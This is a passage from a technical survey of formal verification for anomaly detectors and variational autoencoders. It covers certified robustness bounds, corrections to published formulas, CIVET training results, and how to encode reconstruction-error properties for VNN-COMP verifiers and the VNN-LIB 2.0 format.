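On average, the chance that a normal input scores higher than an anomaly rises from about 9% to 15%, mostly because of the glass and ionosphere datasets. DiffInt also had the best average rank among 23 detectors on 48 datasets, but with the ordinary decoder, which has no certificate. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many anomalies a detector misses in use. Where anomalies are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also looking at the precision-recall curve, which shows how many of the alarms are real.

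Diop and Plantevit report that the inequality held for every test input outside the learned boxes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the theorem covers far fewer inputs than the test did. The theorem applies only to inputs that lie outside every unit's interval in every active feature (one that the intervals noticeably restrict). The test counted an input as outside a box if the product of its memberships was below about 0.12. With 21 features, a membership of 0.9 in each gives a product of 0.11, so even a fairly typical normal input can count as outside.

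At their standard setting, 100% of test anomalies on glass violated every active feature of at least one unit, compared with 10% on ionosphere and none on cardio. The theorem requires this violation for all units, so it may cover even fewer anomalies. On cardio, the inequality therefore held for inputs that the theorem doesn't cover.

Most real anomalies have only a few abnormal features. For these, Diop and Plantevit prove that units lose weight when the input violates their intervals, but they acknowledge that this gives no lower bound on the error. Inputs in a gap between two intervals have no such bound either. DiffInt also clips every feature to between −1 and 1 before scoring, so a reading of 100 counts as 1. With 21 features, the error in that one feature can add no more than about 0.1 to the average. Even where the theorem applies, the bound must exceed the threshold to prove that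 the detector reports the input.

### Guarantees around a known anomaly

If one anomalous input is known, a more modest goal is to prove that small changes to it cannot make the detector miss it. For the detector from Béthune and colleagues, this is as easy as ruling out false alarms, because the detector's design limits how much a change in the input can raise or lower the score.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee for any existing time-series detector by changing how it scores. The method adds random noise to the input many times, scores every noisy copy and uses a percentile of these scores, such as the median, as the new score. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most σ, the new median cannot fall below the 16th percentile of the scores for noisy copies of the original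 input. So if that percentile is above the threshold, no such change can hide the anomaly. Liu and colleagues estimate the percentiles from samples and set the chance of an error in this estimate to at most 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the detector that uses the new score.

Euclidean distance works poorly for time series because a heartbeat that arrives slightly late can be far from the same heartbeat on time. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the guarantee to dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that first stretches or compresses time so that similar shapes line up. Their formula overstates the result. For example, suppose a series of 100 steps rises by 0.1 at each step, and the alignment can shift by at most one step. The formula converts a guarantee within a Euclidean distance of 1.2 into one within a DTW distance of 0.57. But shifting the series one step earlier and adding 0.03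 to every value gives a series at a DTW distance of only 0.33 and a Euclidean distance of 1.29, which is within the converted guarantee but outside the original one.

The formula is correct only if the series changes at a single step. A safe DTW radius is the Euclidean radius minus R, where R is the Euclidean norm of the vector containing the largest change that a permitted shift can cause at each step. Here R is 1, which leaves a DTW radius of 0.2. If a series varies strongly, R may be at least as large as the Euclidean radius, which leaves no safe DTW radius.

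Noise also helps less near anomalies than near normal inputs, if a finding from image classification carries over. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, studied detectors for images from a different source than the training data and found that noise made the scores of such images vary more than those of familiar ones. A wider spread pushes the 16th percentile further below the median, so a proof that the detector keeps reporting the image would fail more often. They note that images very different from the training data can be an exception, because their scores can stay stable and clearly mark them as unfamiliar. Their method uses the median and the spread to resist attacks in both directions, but they test it only against attacks and offer no certificate.

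A different kind of guarantee limits how often a detector misses anomalies on average. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) derives such a guarantee for anomalies drawn from an assumed probability distribution. The guarantee holds if these anomalies have a higher average score than normal data and the trained model makes no estimation error. A detector could satisfy such a guarantee and still miss every anomaly in a small region if the assumed distribution rarely produces anomalies there.

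## Reconstruction guarantees for variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can give a different output each time it runs on the same input. Its encoder maps an input x to a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate of a latent code z. The VAE samples z from the normal distribution with those parameters, and the decoder g maps z to an output. The decoder is deterministic, so for a given input the reconstruction error varies only with z.

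Some users skip the random draw and decode the mean. The VAE is then an ordinary autoencoder, and its worst-case reconstruction error has the same meaning as before. But *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* assumes that the VAE still draws codes at random when it is used, because a later task may depend on that randomness for its robustness.

### Three ways to deal with extreme codes

A variational autoencoder samples its codes from a normal distribution, which can produce any point in the latent space, so a worst-case bound on reconstruction error over all codes must cover the whole space. If the decoder ends in a linear layer, the error is usually unbounded. If a sigmoid keeps the outputs between 0 and 1, the bound is finite but the same for every encoder.

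A useful property has to restrict the codes, average over them or allow a small probability of failure. With a limit t on the squared Euclidean error, the three forms are:

- **Box of codes:** for every z with |zᵢ − μᵢ(x)| ≤ α × σᵢ(x) in each coordinate i, ‖x − g(z)‖² ≤ t
- **Expected error:** for every x in a region, E[‖x − g(z)‖²] ≤ t
- **Probability:** for every x in a region, P(‖x − g(z)‖² ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ

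Suppose the input is 1, the code is a single normally distributed number with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the decoder doubles it. The output has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Over all codes, the squared error has no upper limit, but its expected value is 0.04, and it is at most 0.154 with a probability of 95%. Over codes within two standard deviations of the mean, the squared error is at most 0.16.

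Rare bad outputs may barely change the expected error, because a squared error of 40 in one run out of 1,000 adds only 0.04 to the average. A bound on the expected error still limits how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, if the expected error is at most t, the error exceeds 20t in at most 5% of runs. A probability guarantee, which bounds how often the error exceeds a threshold, does not limit the size of the error in the runs that exceed it.

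### Adding up two small probabilities

One can estimate a failure probability by drawing many codes, but an estimate is not a proof. In 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues showed how to prove an upper limit on the probability that a linear function of the output exceeds zero. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a box of codes.
2. Use bound propagation inside the box to construct a function G(z) that is linear in the code and never smaller than the function of interest, for any input in the region.
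3. Calculate the probability that G(z) is at least zero. This is easy because a linear function of normal variables is itself normal.
4. Add the probability that the code falls outside the box.

> P(violation) ≤ P(G(z) ≥ 0) + P(z outside the box)

A wider box leaves out fewer codes but makes G a looser bound. When each code has 8 values, a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean leaves out 2.1% of codes, and a box extending four leaves out 0.05%. Dvijotham and colleagues choose the box by gradient descent, since the whole right-hand side is differentiable.

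They tested the method on a neural process trained on cumulative distribution functions, which never fall as the input grows. For input intervals of width 0.02, they computed an upper and a lower limit on the prediction, each of which holds with a probability of at least 99%. Both limits rose as the input grew, as they should. This doesn't prove that each predicted function rises, because a function can dip while staying between two rising limits.

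This method is hard to apply to a VAE's reconstruction error for two reasons. First, the squared error isn't linear. The L-infinity error can be written as linear constraints, but a 784-pixel image needs 1,568 of them, and their failure probabilities add up. To keep the total below 1%, each constraint could fail with a probability of only about 0.0006%. Second, when the encoder's input varies over a region, the standard deviation σ(x), which multiplies the random noise, varies too. Dvijotham and colleagues left such products to later work.

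### Bounding the decoder's error over a box of codes

In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) bounded the squared error directly. They fixed one image x and let the code vary in a box around its mean, so the proof covers the decoder but not disturbances to the input.

Their baseline is simple bound propagation, which gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each output pixel. The error bound is then

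> ‖x − g(z)‖² ≤ Σ max(|uᵢ − xᵢ|, |xᵢ − lᵢ|)²

This formula assumes that all pixels can reach their maximum error at the same time. For example, suppose a decoder has one code value z between −1 and 1 and two output pixels, h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z), and the image is (0, 0). Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the formula gives 2. But at least one pixel is zero for every z, so the true maximum is 1.

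The semidefinite method keeps track of how the pixels depend on one another. It describes a ReLU neuron with incoming sum v and output h by three constraints:

> h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h(h − v) ≤ 0

The first two constraints make h at least as large as both 0 and v, and the third then forces h to equal one of them. Known bounds on a neuron's value give another quadratic constraint. For example, h² ≤ h holds exactly when h lies between 0 and 1. These constraints are exact, but finding the largest error under them is as hard as the original problem.

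The relaxation looks instead for a way to add up the constraints, each with a non-negative weight, so that they prove a limit. For the two-pixel decoder, one such sum is

> 1 − h₁² − h₂² = [z(h₁ − h₂) − h₁² − h₂²] + [h₁ + h₂ − h₁² − h₂²] + ½(1 − z²) + ½(1 − h₁ − h₂)² + ½(z − h₁ + h₂)²

The first bracket is non-negative because of the ReLU constraints, the second because both neurons lie between 0 and 1, and the next term because z lies between −1 and 1. The last two terms are squares. The left-hand side is therefore never negative, which proves that the squared error is at most 1, and this bound is exact.

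For a real network, a program searches for the weights on the constraints. The remainder after subtracting the weighted constraints must be a sum of squares, which it is when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. This condition gives the method its name. The method is sound, but it is not complete because some true bounds have no proof of this form.

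Standard solvers store the matrices explicitly, which would take about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. Dathathri and colleagues' solver doesn't store them, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of activations. It improves the weights step by step and estimates the smallest eigenvalue at each step. For the VAE, an estimate takes about 0.2 seconds and an exact calculation two hours, so the solver does the exact calculation only for the final bound. If the eigenvalue is slightly negative, a correction loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

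### What the MNIST proofs cover

The test network was a VAE for handwritten digits with a convolutional decoder of about 10,000 activations. Dathathri and colleagues set the limit on the squared error to 40.97 and tried to prove it for 100 images at different values of α, the size of the box in standard deviations. Simple bound propagation proved the limit for half of the images at an α of about 0.01, and the semidefinite method did so at about 0.5. Up to an α of 0.1, the semidefinite method proved the limit for almost every image on which an attack found no violation, so a better verifier could have proved it for few others.

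Each proof took up to seven hours on one GPU. At that rate, verifying all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set could take eight years.

The limit of 40.97 is generous because it is the median squared distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image with a different label. For half of the images, an image of some other digit would therefore pass the test. The limit also depends on labels, although the VAE was trained without them.

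The boxes are small compared with the spread of the codes that the VAE draws. The encoder ends in 16 outputs, presumably 8 means and 8 standard deviations. If so, all 8 code values fall within half a standard deviation of their means in only about one run in 2,000. A box that covers 95% of runs needs an α of about 2.7. The proofs are therefore more informative about a VAE that decodes the mean, with some margin for error, than about one that draws its codes at random.

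### Bounding the expected error

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, suggested the expected error as the more natural property, because the decoder receives random codes in practice. Their version requires the expected squared error to stay below a limit for every image in a set, so it covers both the encoder and the decoder. The expected squared error equals the squared distance from the image to the average output, plus the variance of the output, so a VAE can fail if either term is too large.

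They listed this property as an example of what their framework can express, but ran their experiments on networks with random weights or random dropout. The framework extends the weighted sums above to random quantities, with functions in place of fixed weights. In its simplest form, it bounds a curve by a straight line, so it needs only the mean of the random variable.

The paper's introductory example seeks an upper bound on the expectation of e^(−X), where X lies between 0 and 1. The curve never rises above the line 1 − 0.632X there, so the expectation is at most 1 − 0.632 × E[X]. The paper takes the mean of X to be 1 and gets a bound of 0.37. However, X follows a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, which lowers its mean to 0.54. The correct bound is 0.66 and the true expectation is 0.61, so the printed bound is too low. The theorem behind the method does not depend on this example,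 and 0.66 still improves on the bound of 1 obtained by ignoring the distribution.

The framework requires every layer's values to be bounded, but a VAE's code is unbounded. Berrada and colleagues truncated their random weights at three standard deviations. Doing the same to a VAE with 32 code values would change about 8% of the draws, the extreme codes most likely to produce large errors, and the proof would apply only to the altered VAE.

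### From a probability to a box

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) proves the probability form for a whole region of inputs. It also introduces CIVET, a method that trains a VAE so that such proofs succeed. The proof works as follows:

1. Bound propagation sends a box of inputs through the encoder and returns a range for each mean and each standard deviation.
2. From these ranges, one computes a support set. This is a box of codes that contains the random code with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whichever input from the region the VAE receives.
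3. Bound propagation sends the support set through the decoder and returns an upper limit on the error.

The code lands in the support set with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, the error is within the limit. The third step no longer involves randomness, so it is an ordinary verification problem for the decoder. The argument resembles the 2018 one that adds two probabilities, except that it requires the probability of a violation inside the box to be zero.

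Finding the support set for one code value only requires checking the largest standard deviation with either end of the range of means, since those distributions put the most probability outside a symmetric box. If the mean lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation lies between 1 and 2, and δ is 0.05, the support set runs from −3.54 to 4.54. With mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a code exceeds the upper end with probability 3.8% and falls below the lower end with probability 1.2%, for a total of 5%.

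When the code has several values, each needs a higher probability of being inside the box, because all of them must be inside at once. For 32 values and a total probability of 95%, each must be inside with a probability of 99.84%. If the encoder's output were fixed, the box would have to extend about 3.2 standard deviations either side of the mean, more than six times the 0.5 standard deviations at which Dathathri and colleagues could verify half of their images.

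### How CIVET trains a VAE

CIVET uses three support sets, with δ set to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, and adds up the decoder's error limits:

> loss = 0.65 × limit(δ = 0.35) + 0.15 × limit(δ = 0.2) + 0.15 × limit(δ = 0.05)

The first weight is the probability mass inside the smallest box, and each later weight is the mass that the next box adds. Large boxes receive little weight because they produce very loose limits and add little coverage. For a normal distribution, widening an interval from ±3 to ±4 standard deviations makes it a third longer but raises its coverage only from 99.73% to 99.99%.

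Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the encoder and decoder together. Training begins with 250 batches on the ordinary VAE loss. Over the next 250, the researchers add the CIVET loss and increase the input box from zero to its final size.

The table compares CIVET with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains on inputs that an attack has altered. It gives mean squared errors per pixel on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certified error, averaged over the test images, is a proven limit that holds with a probability of at least 95%. The last column gives the error under the stronger of two attacks.

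| Dataset and ε | Training | Ordinary error | Certified error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0873 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0922 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0386 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0261 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 |
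| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0801 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

The certificates for ordinary training on MNIST are uninformative because even a decoder that always outputs a black image would have an error of only about 0.11. For adversarial training, the certified error seems to be high mostly because the bounds are loose. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the attacks produced an error of only 0.0102, but the certified error was 0.0648. The adversarially trained VAE may be nearly as robust as the one trained with CIVET, but these bounds can't prove it.

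CIVET's ordinary errors were higher, by 17% in the mildest MNIST setting and by about half in the harder CIFAR-10 setting. Training also took longer. In that CIFAR-10 setting, it took 296 minutes on one GPU, compared with 45 for ordinary training and 68 for adversarial training. Using a single support set cut this to 86 minutes but raised the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0219. A variant that propagates a much smaller box around an attacked input lowered the ordinary error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

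When someone can choose how to train the VAE, simple bound propagation now gives useful limits over much larger boxes of codes, so seven-hour semidefinite proofs are hard to justify. The semidefinite method is still useful for a VAE that someone else has already trained.

A probability of 95% may be too low for some uses. A VAE that runs 1,000 times a second could produce 50 outputs a second whose errors the guarantee doesn't limit. A smaller δ would reduce that number but would require larger support sets, which would loosen the limits.

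### A test on radio channels

The researchers also trained FIRE, a VAE that predicts the radio channel from a base station to a phone from measurements of the channel in the other direction. The property concerns prediction rather than reconstruction, because the output should match the measured channel to the phone, not the input. The data are 10,000 measurements from a 10 by 7 metre room.

They measured quality by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and 0 dB means the error is as strong as the signal. With disturbances of up to 25% of the average signal amplitude, the certified ratio was −2.35 dB for ordinary training, 3.17 dB for adversarial training and 13.88 dB for CIVET. The ratio for ordinary training is worse than predicting zero everywhere would achieve, while CIVET's means the error has about 4% of the signal's power. Without disturbances, CIVET scored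 15.82 dB and ordinary training 17.79 dB.

The attack results on FIRE are less reliable than the certificates. An attack on the VAE with ordinary training lowered the ratio to 5.35 dB with disturbances of up to 15%, but only to 14.32 dB with disturbances of up to 20%. The 20% limit allows every disturbance that the 15% limit does, so the 20% attack must have missed much more damaging disturbances, unless one of the figures is a misprint.

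### Lipschitz guarantees compare two reconstructions

Before CIVET, the main way to train a VAE with a guarantee was to limit its Lipschitz constants, as *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* did in 2021. Let z be a random code for the clean input x, and z′ a random code for x + d. The guarantee is

> P(‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ r) ≥ p for every disturbance d with Euclidean length up to m

Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and suppose the encoder's standard deviations σ are fixed. The two outputs are at most a times as far apart as the two codes. The expected squared distance between the codes is at most b²‖d‖² + 4‖σ‖², where the first term comes from the disturbance and the second from the random draws. Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the probability that the outputs are more than r apart, and solving for the size of the disturbance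 gives

> m = √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

For example, let a, b and r all be 2, let p be 0.9 and let σ have length 0.1. Then m is 0.12, whereas without randomness it would be r/(ab) = 0.5. If the length of σ exceeds 0.16, the formula gives no guarantee even for an undisturbed input, because two draws for the same input may differ too much.

The formula is stricter than necessary if the two draws are independent. Their variances then add, so 2‖σ‖² can replace 4‖σ‖², which raises m to 0.14 in the example. The paper derives a second margin from the tail of the chi-squared distribution and uses the larger of the two.

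This margin holds for every input, and one can set it before training by choosing a, b and σ, whereas a CIVET certificate covers only the boxes on which someone has run the verifier. But like epsilon-delta robustness, the Lipschitz guarantee bounds the reconstruction error only when combined with the error on the clean input x. If the output for x is within distance e of x with probability q, then the output for the disturbed input is within e + r of x with probability at least p + q − 1.

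*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* compares the two training methods by their certified reconstruction errors.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary error, Lipschitz | Ordinary error, CIVET | Certified error, Lipschitz | Certified error, CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
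| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

CIVET has lower ordinary error than the Lipschitz method in all four settings and lower certified error in three. Its large lead on CIFAR-10 comes from a convolutional network, whereas the Lipschitz work had reported results only for fully connected networks on MNIST. On MNIST, where both methods use the same fully connected design, their certified errors are close.

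On MNIST, network design mattered more than the choice between these two methods. At ε = 0.1, CIVET's certified error was 0.0230 with the fully connected network and 10 code values, but 0.0089 with a convolutional network and 32 code values.

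## Running these properties on verifiers built for classifiers

Most of the proofs about autoencoders and detectors used a general-purpose SMT solver or software that researchers wrote for their own paper. Other groups maintain verifiers built for neural networks and compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen such tools. Their developers designed them mostly for classifiers and controllers, but they can also prove properties of autoencoders once the reconstruction error is made part of the network.

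### Turning the reconstruction error into an output

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the property that a standard verifier checks as g(N(x)) > 0, where N(x) is the network's output. For a classifier, g is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The function g takes only the output, but reconstruction error also depends on the input.

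The way round this is to add layers to the autoencoder f that compute the error:

1. A skip connection carries a copy of the input past the autoencoder.
2. A linear layer subtracts the output from the input: dᵢ = xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ.
3. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate produce the absolute value: |dᵢ| = ReLU(dᵢ) + ReLU(−dᵢ).
4. For the L1 distance, a linear layer adds up the absolute values. For the L-infinity distance, further ReLU neurons find the largest one by comparing two at a time: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).
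5. A last linear layer subtracts the result from the limit t.

The extended network has one output, which is positive exactly when the reconstruction error is below t. A verifier can treat this as an ordinary ReLU network with an ordinary property. Replacing t with the threshold τ gives the test for false alarms, and reversing the sign of the output gives the test for missed anomalies.

Support for skip connections varies. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier nnenum gained only "some support" for them in 2026. If a tool lacks it, one can add neurons to each layer of the autoencoder to pass the input along. A ReLU would set negative values to zero, but the lower bounds of an input box are known, so one can subtract them first and add them back at the end. The added neurons are then always active and need no case splits. A VNN-COMP benchmark with parallel computation paths similarly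 stacks them into a single fully connected network because many tools accept only such networks.

### 1,568 inequalities instead of 9

For an image with 784 pixels, the added layers contain 1,568 ReLU neurons for the absolute values and another 783 for the maximum. An exact method might have to split cases on any of them. With the L-infinity distance, stopping after the subtraction and giving the verifier a list of inequalities takes less computation. Each pixel needs two inequalities, dᵢ ≤ t and −dᵢ ≤ t, which makes 1,568 in total, compared with 9 for class-change robustness with ten classes.

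| Property | Ways to violate it | Does the input appear in the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Class-change robustness, ten classes | 9 | No |
| Worst-case reconstruction error, L-infinity | 1,568 | Yes |
| Epsilon-delta robustness, L-infinity | 1,568 | No |
| Worst deviation of one DEAN submodel | 2 | No |
| No missed anomaly, autoencoder | 1, made up of 1,568 conditions | Yes |

The list is 174 times as long as the classifier's, but this is less of a problem than the ratio suggests, because the length grows only in proportion to the number of pixels and the number of on-off combinations of the autoencoder's neurons stays the same. Fast approximate bounds can also settle the easy inequalities, such as those for edge pixels that are always black, leaving only the rest for the exact search. The competition already includes a classifier with 200 classes, whose property needs 199 inequalities.

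Proving that a detector misses no anomalies in a region is difficult because the detector catches an input if any pixel has a large error, and that pixel can differ between inputs. A verifier that looks for one pixel with a large error throughout the region can therefore fail even when the property holds. To avoid this, it has to divide the region or compute the maximum pixel error inside the network. One of the competition's object-detection benchmarks has the same logical form, because its property holds if at least one predicted box still detects the object.

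The specification is therefore the new part of the problem. Someone has to choose the error, the distance, the region and the limit, because a verifier can't supply them. The decision procedure, which searches for a violation or proves that there is none, is the same as for a classifier. It is also getting easier to build. Researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write a verifier called vibecheck over two months, and it was the runner-up in the 2026 competition.

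### Why the verifier has to keep track of the input

Some methods give poor results on the extended network even though it fits the format. The small autoencoder with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and outputs (2h, −2h) shows why. Its worst-case reconstruction error is exactly 3 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Simple bound propagation calculates a separate interval for each value:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2.
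- The first output, 2h, lies between 0 and 4.
- The first difference, x₁ − 2h, lies between −1 − 4 = −5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The second difference, x₂ + 2h, lies between −1 and 5 by the same arithmetic, so the proven limit on the error is 5.

The subtraction loses precision because it combines an input of x₁ = −1 with an output of 4, but the network outputs 4 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The output interval from 0 to 4 is already exact, so even a complete verifier would give a limit of 5 if it returned only the exact range of each output and left the subtraction to the user.

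Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x₁ and x₂ as symbols until the end. For any v between −2 and 2, ReLU(v) is at least 0 and at most 0.5v + 1, which is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends. Substituting x₁ − x₂ for v gives

> x₁ − 2h ≥ x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) − 2 = x₂ − 2 ≥ −3
>
> x₂ + 2h ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Because h is never negative, x₁ − 2h is also at most 1 and x₂ + 2h is at least −1, so the proven limit is 3, the exact value. One of the inputs cancels in each line, which can happen only if the subtraction is inside the network that the verifier analyses.

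Zonotopes do the same thing in another way. A zonotope represents every value in the network as a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, the method replaces the ReLU with 0.5(e₁ − e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃, where e₃ stands for the approximation error. The first difference becomes e₂ − 1 − e₃, which lies between −3 and 1. The verifier PyRAT uses zonotopes, and its developers say they let it handle the competition's new properties that relate inputs to outputs.

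The linear bounds are exact here because the line touches the ReLU at both ends of its range and the worst input lies at one of those ends. In deeper networks they are usually too loose, and complete verifiers then use branch and bound. Whenever a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU neuron "on" and one with it "off", and computes a tighter bound for each. Ren and colleagues found that splitting nearly always improves the bound, so their method splits several neurons at once and then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. On classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%. The method should work on reconstruction errors too, because the extended network consists of the same kinds of layers.

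But branching cannot replace symbolic bounds. If the neuron in the small autoencoder is on, h still lies between 0 and 2, and separate intervals still give a limit of 5.

None of this matters when the property compares the output with something fixed. Pal and Johnson measured the output's distance from an undisturbed signal, and epsilon-delta robustness uses its distance from the output at the reference input. In both cases, exact output ranges are enough to decide the property exactly.

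### The choice of distance

The usual training loss is the squared error, the sum of all the dᵢ². QUGA excludes it because squares fall outside linear arithmetic.

The squared error is hard to maximise even when all the neurons are fixed. It is convex, so its largest value is at a corner of the region, but a 784-dimensional box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners and no known fast method always finds the right one. Minimising the error is much easier, because efficient solvers exist for minimising convex quadratic functions under linear constraints. Squared error therefore hinders proofs about missed anomalies less than it hinders proofs about the worst-case reconstruction error.

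One alternative is to prove a limit on the L-infinity error, which is the largest error of any pixel, and convert it to a limit on the squared error. The conversion is loose. If the L-infinity error is t, the squared error of a 784-pixel image lies between t² and 784t², so for t = 0.1 it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 7.84. Dathathri and colleagues set a squared-error limit of 40.97 for their digit VAE. Proving that limit by conversion would require showing that no pixel is ever wrong by more than about 0.23. But if the edge of a stroke shifts slightly and 20 pixels change from black to white, the L-infinity error is 1, even though the squared error is only 20 and within the limit.

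The tighter bound suggested for RandNet, which adds up the squares of each coordinate's worst error, also works here. On the small autoencoder it is 3² + 3² = 18, which is exact because both coordinates reach their worst error at the same input.

The L1 distance is linear for each on-off combination of the neurons that compute the absolute values, but a bound on it cannot be split into two inequalities per pixel. Without those neurons, the bound would need 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities, one for every pattern of plus and minus signs.

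Bound propagation can handle squares directly by replacing the curve with a straight line, as it does for a ReLU. If d lies between l and u, then

> d² ≤ (l + u)d − lu

For d between −3 and 1, the right-hand side is 3 − 2d. It is exact at both ends, but at d = −1 it gives 5 instead of 1. Such bounds are loose when the range is wide and tighten as the verifier divides the region. The semidefinite method used for the digit VAE keeps the squares exact but is much slower.

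The VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf could serve as a template. In it, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and added layers use quadratic and trigonometric functions to calculate how far these settings violate the grid's physical constraints. Added layers could compute the squared reconstruction error in the same way, and several tools in the competition accept such functions.

### Can a specification mention both input and output?

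The competition's tools read the property from a file in the VNN-LIB format. In version 1.0, variables beginning with X are inputs, those beginning with Y are outputs, and the file describes a counterexample. If no input fits the description, the property holds.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include a benchmark that needed both kinds of variable in one condition. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its property requires the network's output to stay close to a linear function of the input:

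> Ax + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

Its contributors added a skip connection because of what they call "the VNN-LIB limitation". Setting A to the identity matrix, b to zero, and the margins to −t and t turns this property into the condition that the reconstruction error is at most t. The competition's tools have therefore already worked on properties of exactly this form, although not on autoencoders.

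Version 2.0 removes the need for the skip connection in the file. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its grammar and typing rules. An arithmetic expression may now contain any declared input, output or hidden value, as long as they all have the same numeric type. Apart from a line for the version number, the following file describes an input for which the small autoencoder's error exceeds 3:

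```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (> (- X[0] Y[0]) 3.0)
            (> (- Y[0] X[0]) 3.0)
            (> (- X[1] Y[1]) 3.0)
            (> (- Y[1] X[1]) 3.0)))
```

No such input exists, so a correct verifier should return "unsatisfiable".

Sources differ on what version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both may be right in practice, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and tool developers implemented incompatible variants, so a contributor could not rely on every tool accepting such constraints.

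A specification that refers to the input directly also lets the verifier check the same file that runs in the finished system. Roy and colleagues point out this advantage for networks that users merge before verification, because the merged file is not the one that runs. An autoencoder with added error layers has the same problem, and a mistake in those layers could invalidate the proof. With version 2.0, the verifier can check the original autoencoder and add the layers internally if it needs them.

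The new format also allows conditions on hidden values, including the latent code, and Roy and colleagues mention encoder-decoder networks as a reason for this. A file can declare two copies of one network, so the direct test for whether two regions of heartbeats share a latent code can be written as a single file.

Multiplication is allowed, so the squared error can be written too. A given tool may not be able to solve the resulting problem, and the standard defines named subsets of the language so that developers can declare which ones their tool supports. The language cannot express probabilities, so for a VAE that draws its codes at random, someone first has to turn the random draw into a box of codes, as CIVET does with its support sets.

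Networks run with rounded numbers, but many verifiers treat a network as an exact function of real numbers. By choosing the type "real" in the example, the user explicitly permits the verifier to do this and accepts that rounding could make the result wrong.

### No benchmark for reconstruction

Neither competition report names an autoencoder or an anomaly detector among its benchmarks, of which there were 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Three benchmarks in both years contain a generative network:

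- **cGAN:** a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the given distance.
- **LinearizeNN:** a generator produces the view from the taxiing aircraft, and the controller's output must stay close to the linear function.
- **Distribution shift:** a generative model distorts a handwritten digit, and a classifier must still recognise it.

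In all three, the property concerns the output of the second network, so it does not directly constrain the generated image. In cGAN, the second network also scores each image for how real it looks. This score resembles an anomaly score, but the property does not use it.

Epsilon-delta robustness is closer to some of the properties tested in the competition. For example, one benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, and requires their predictions to stay within set limits when sensor readings are disturbed.

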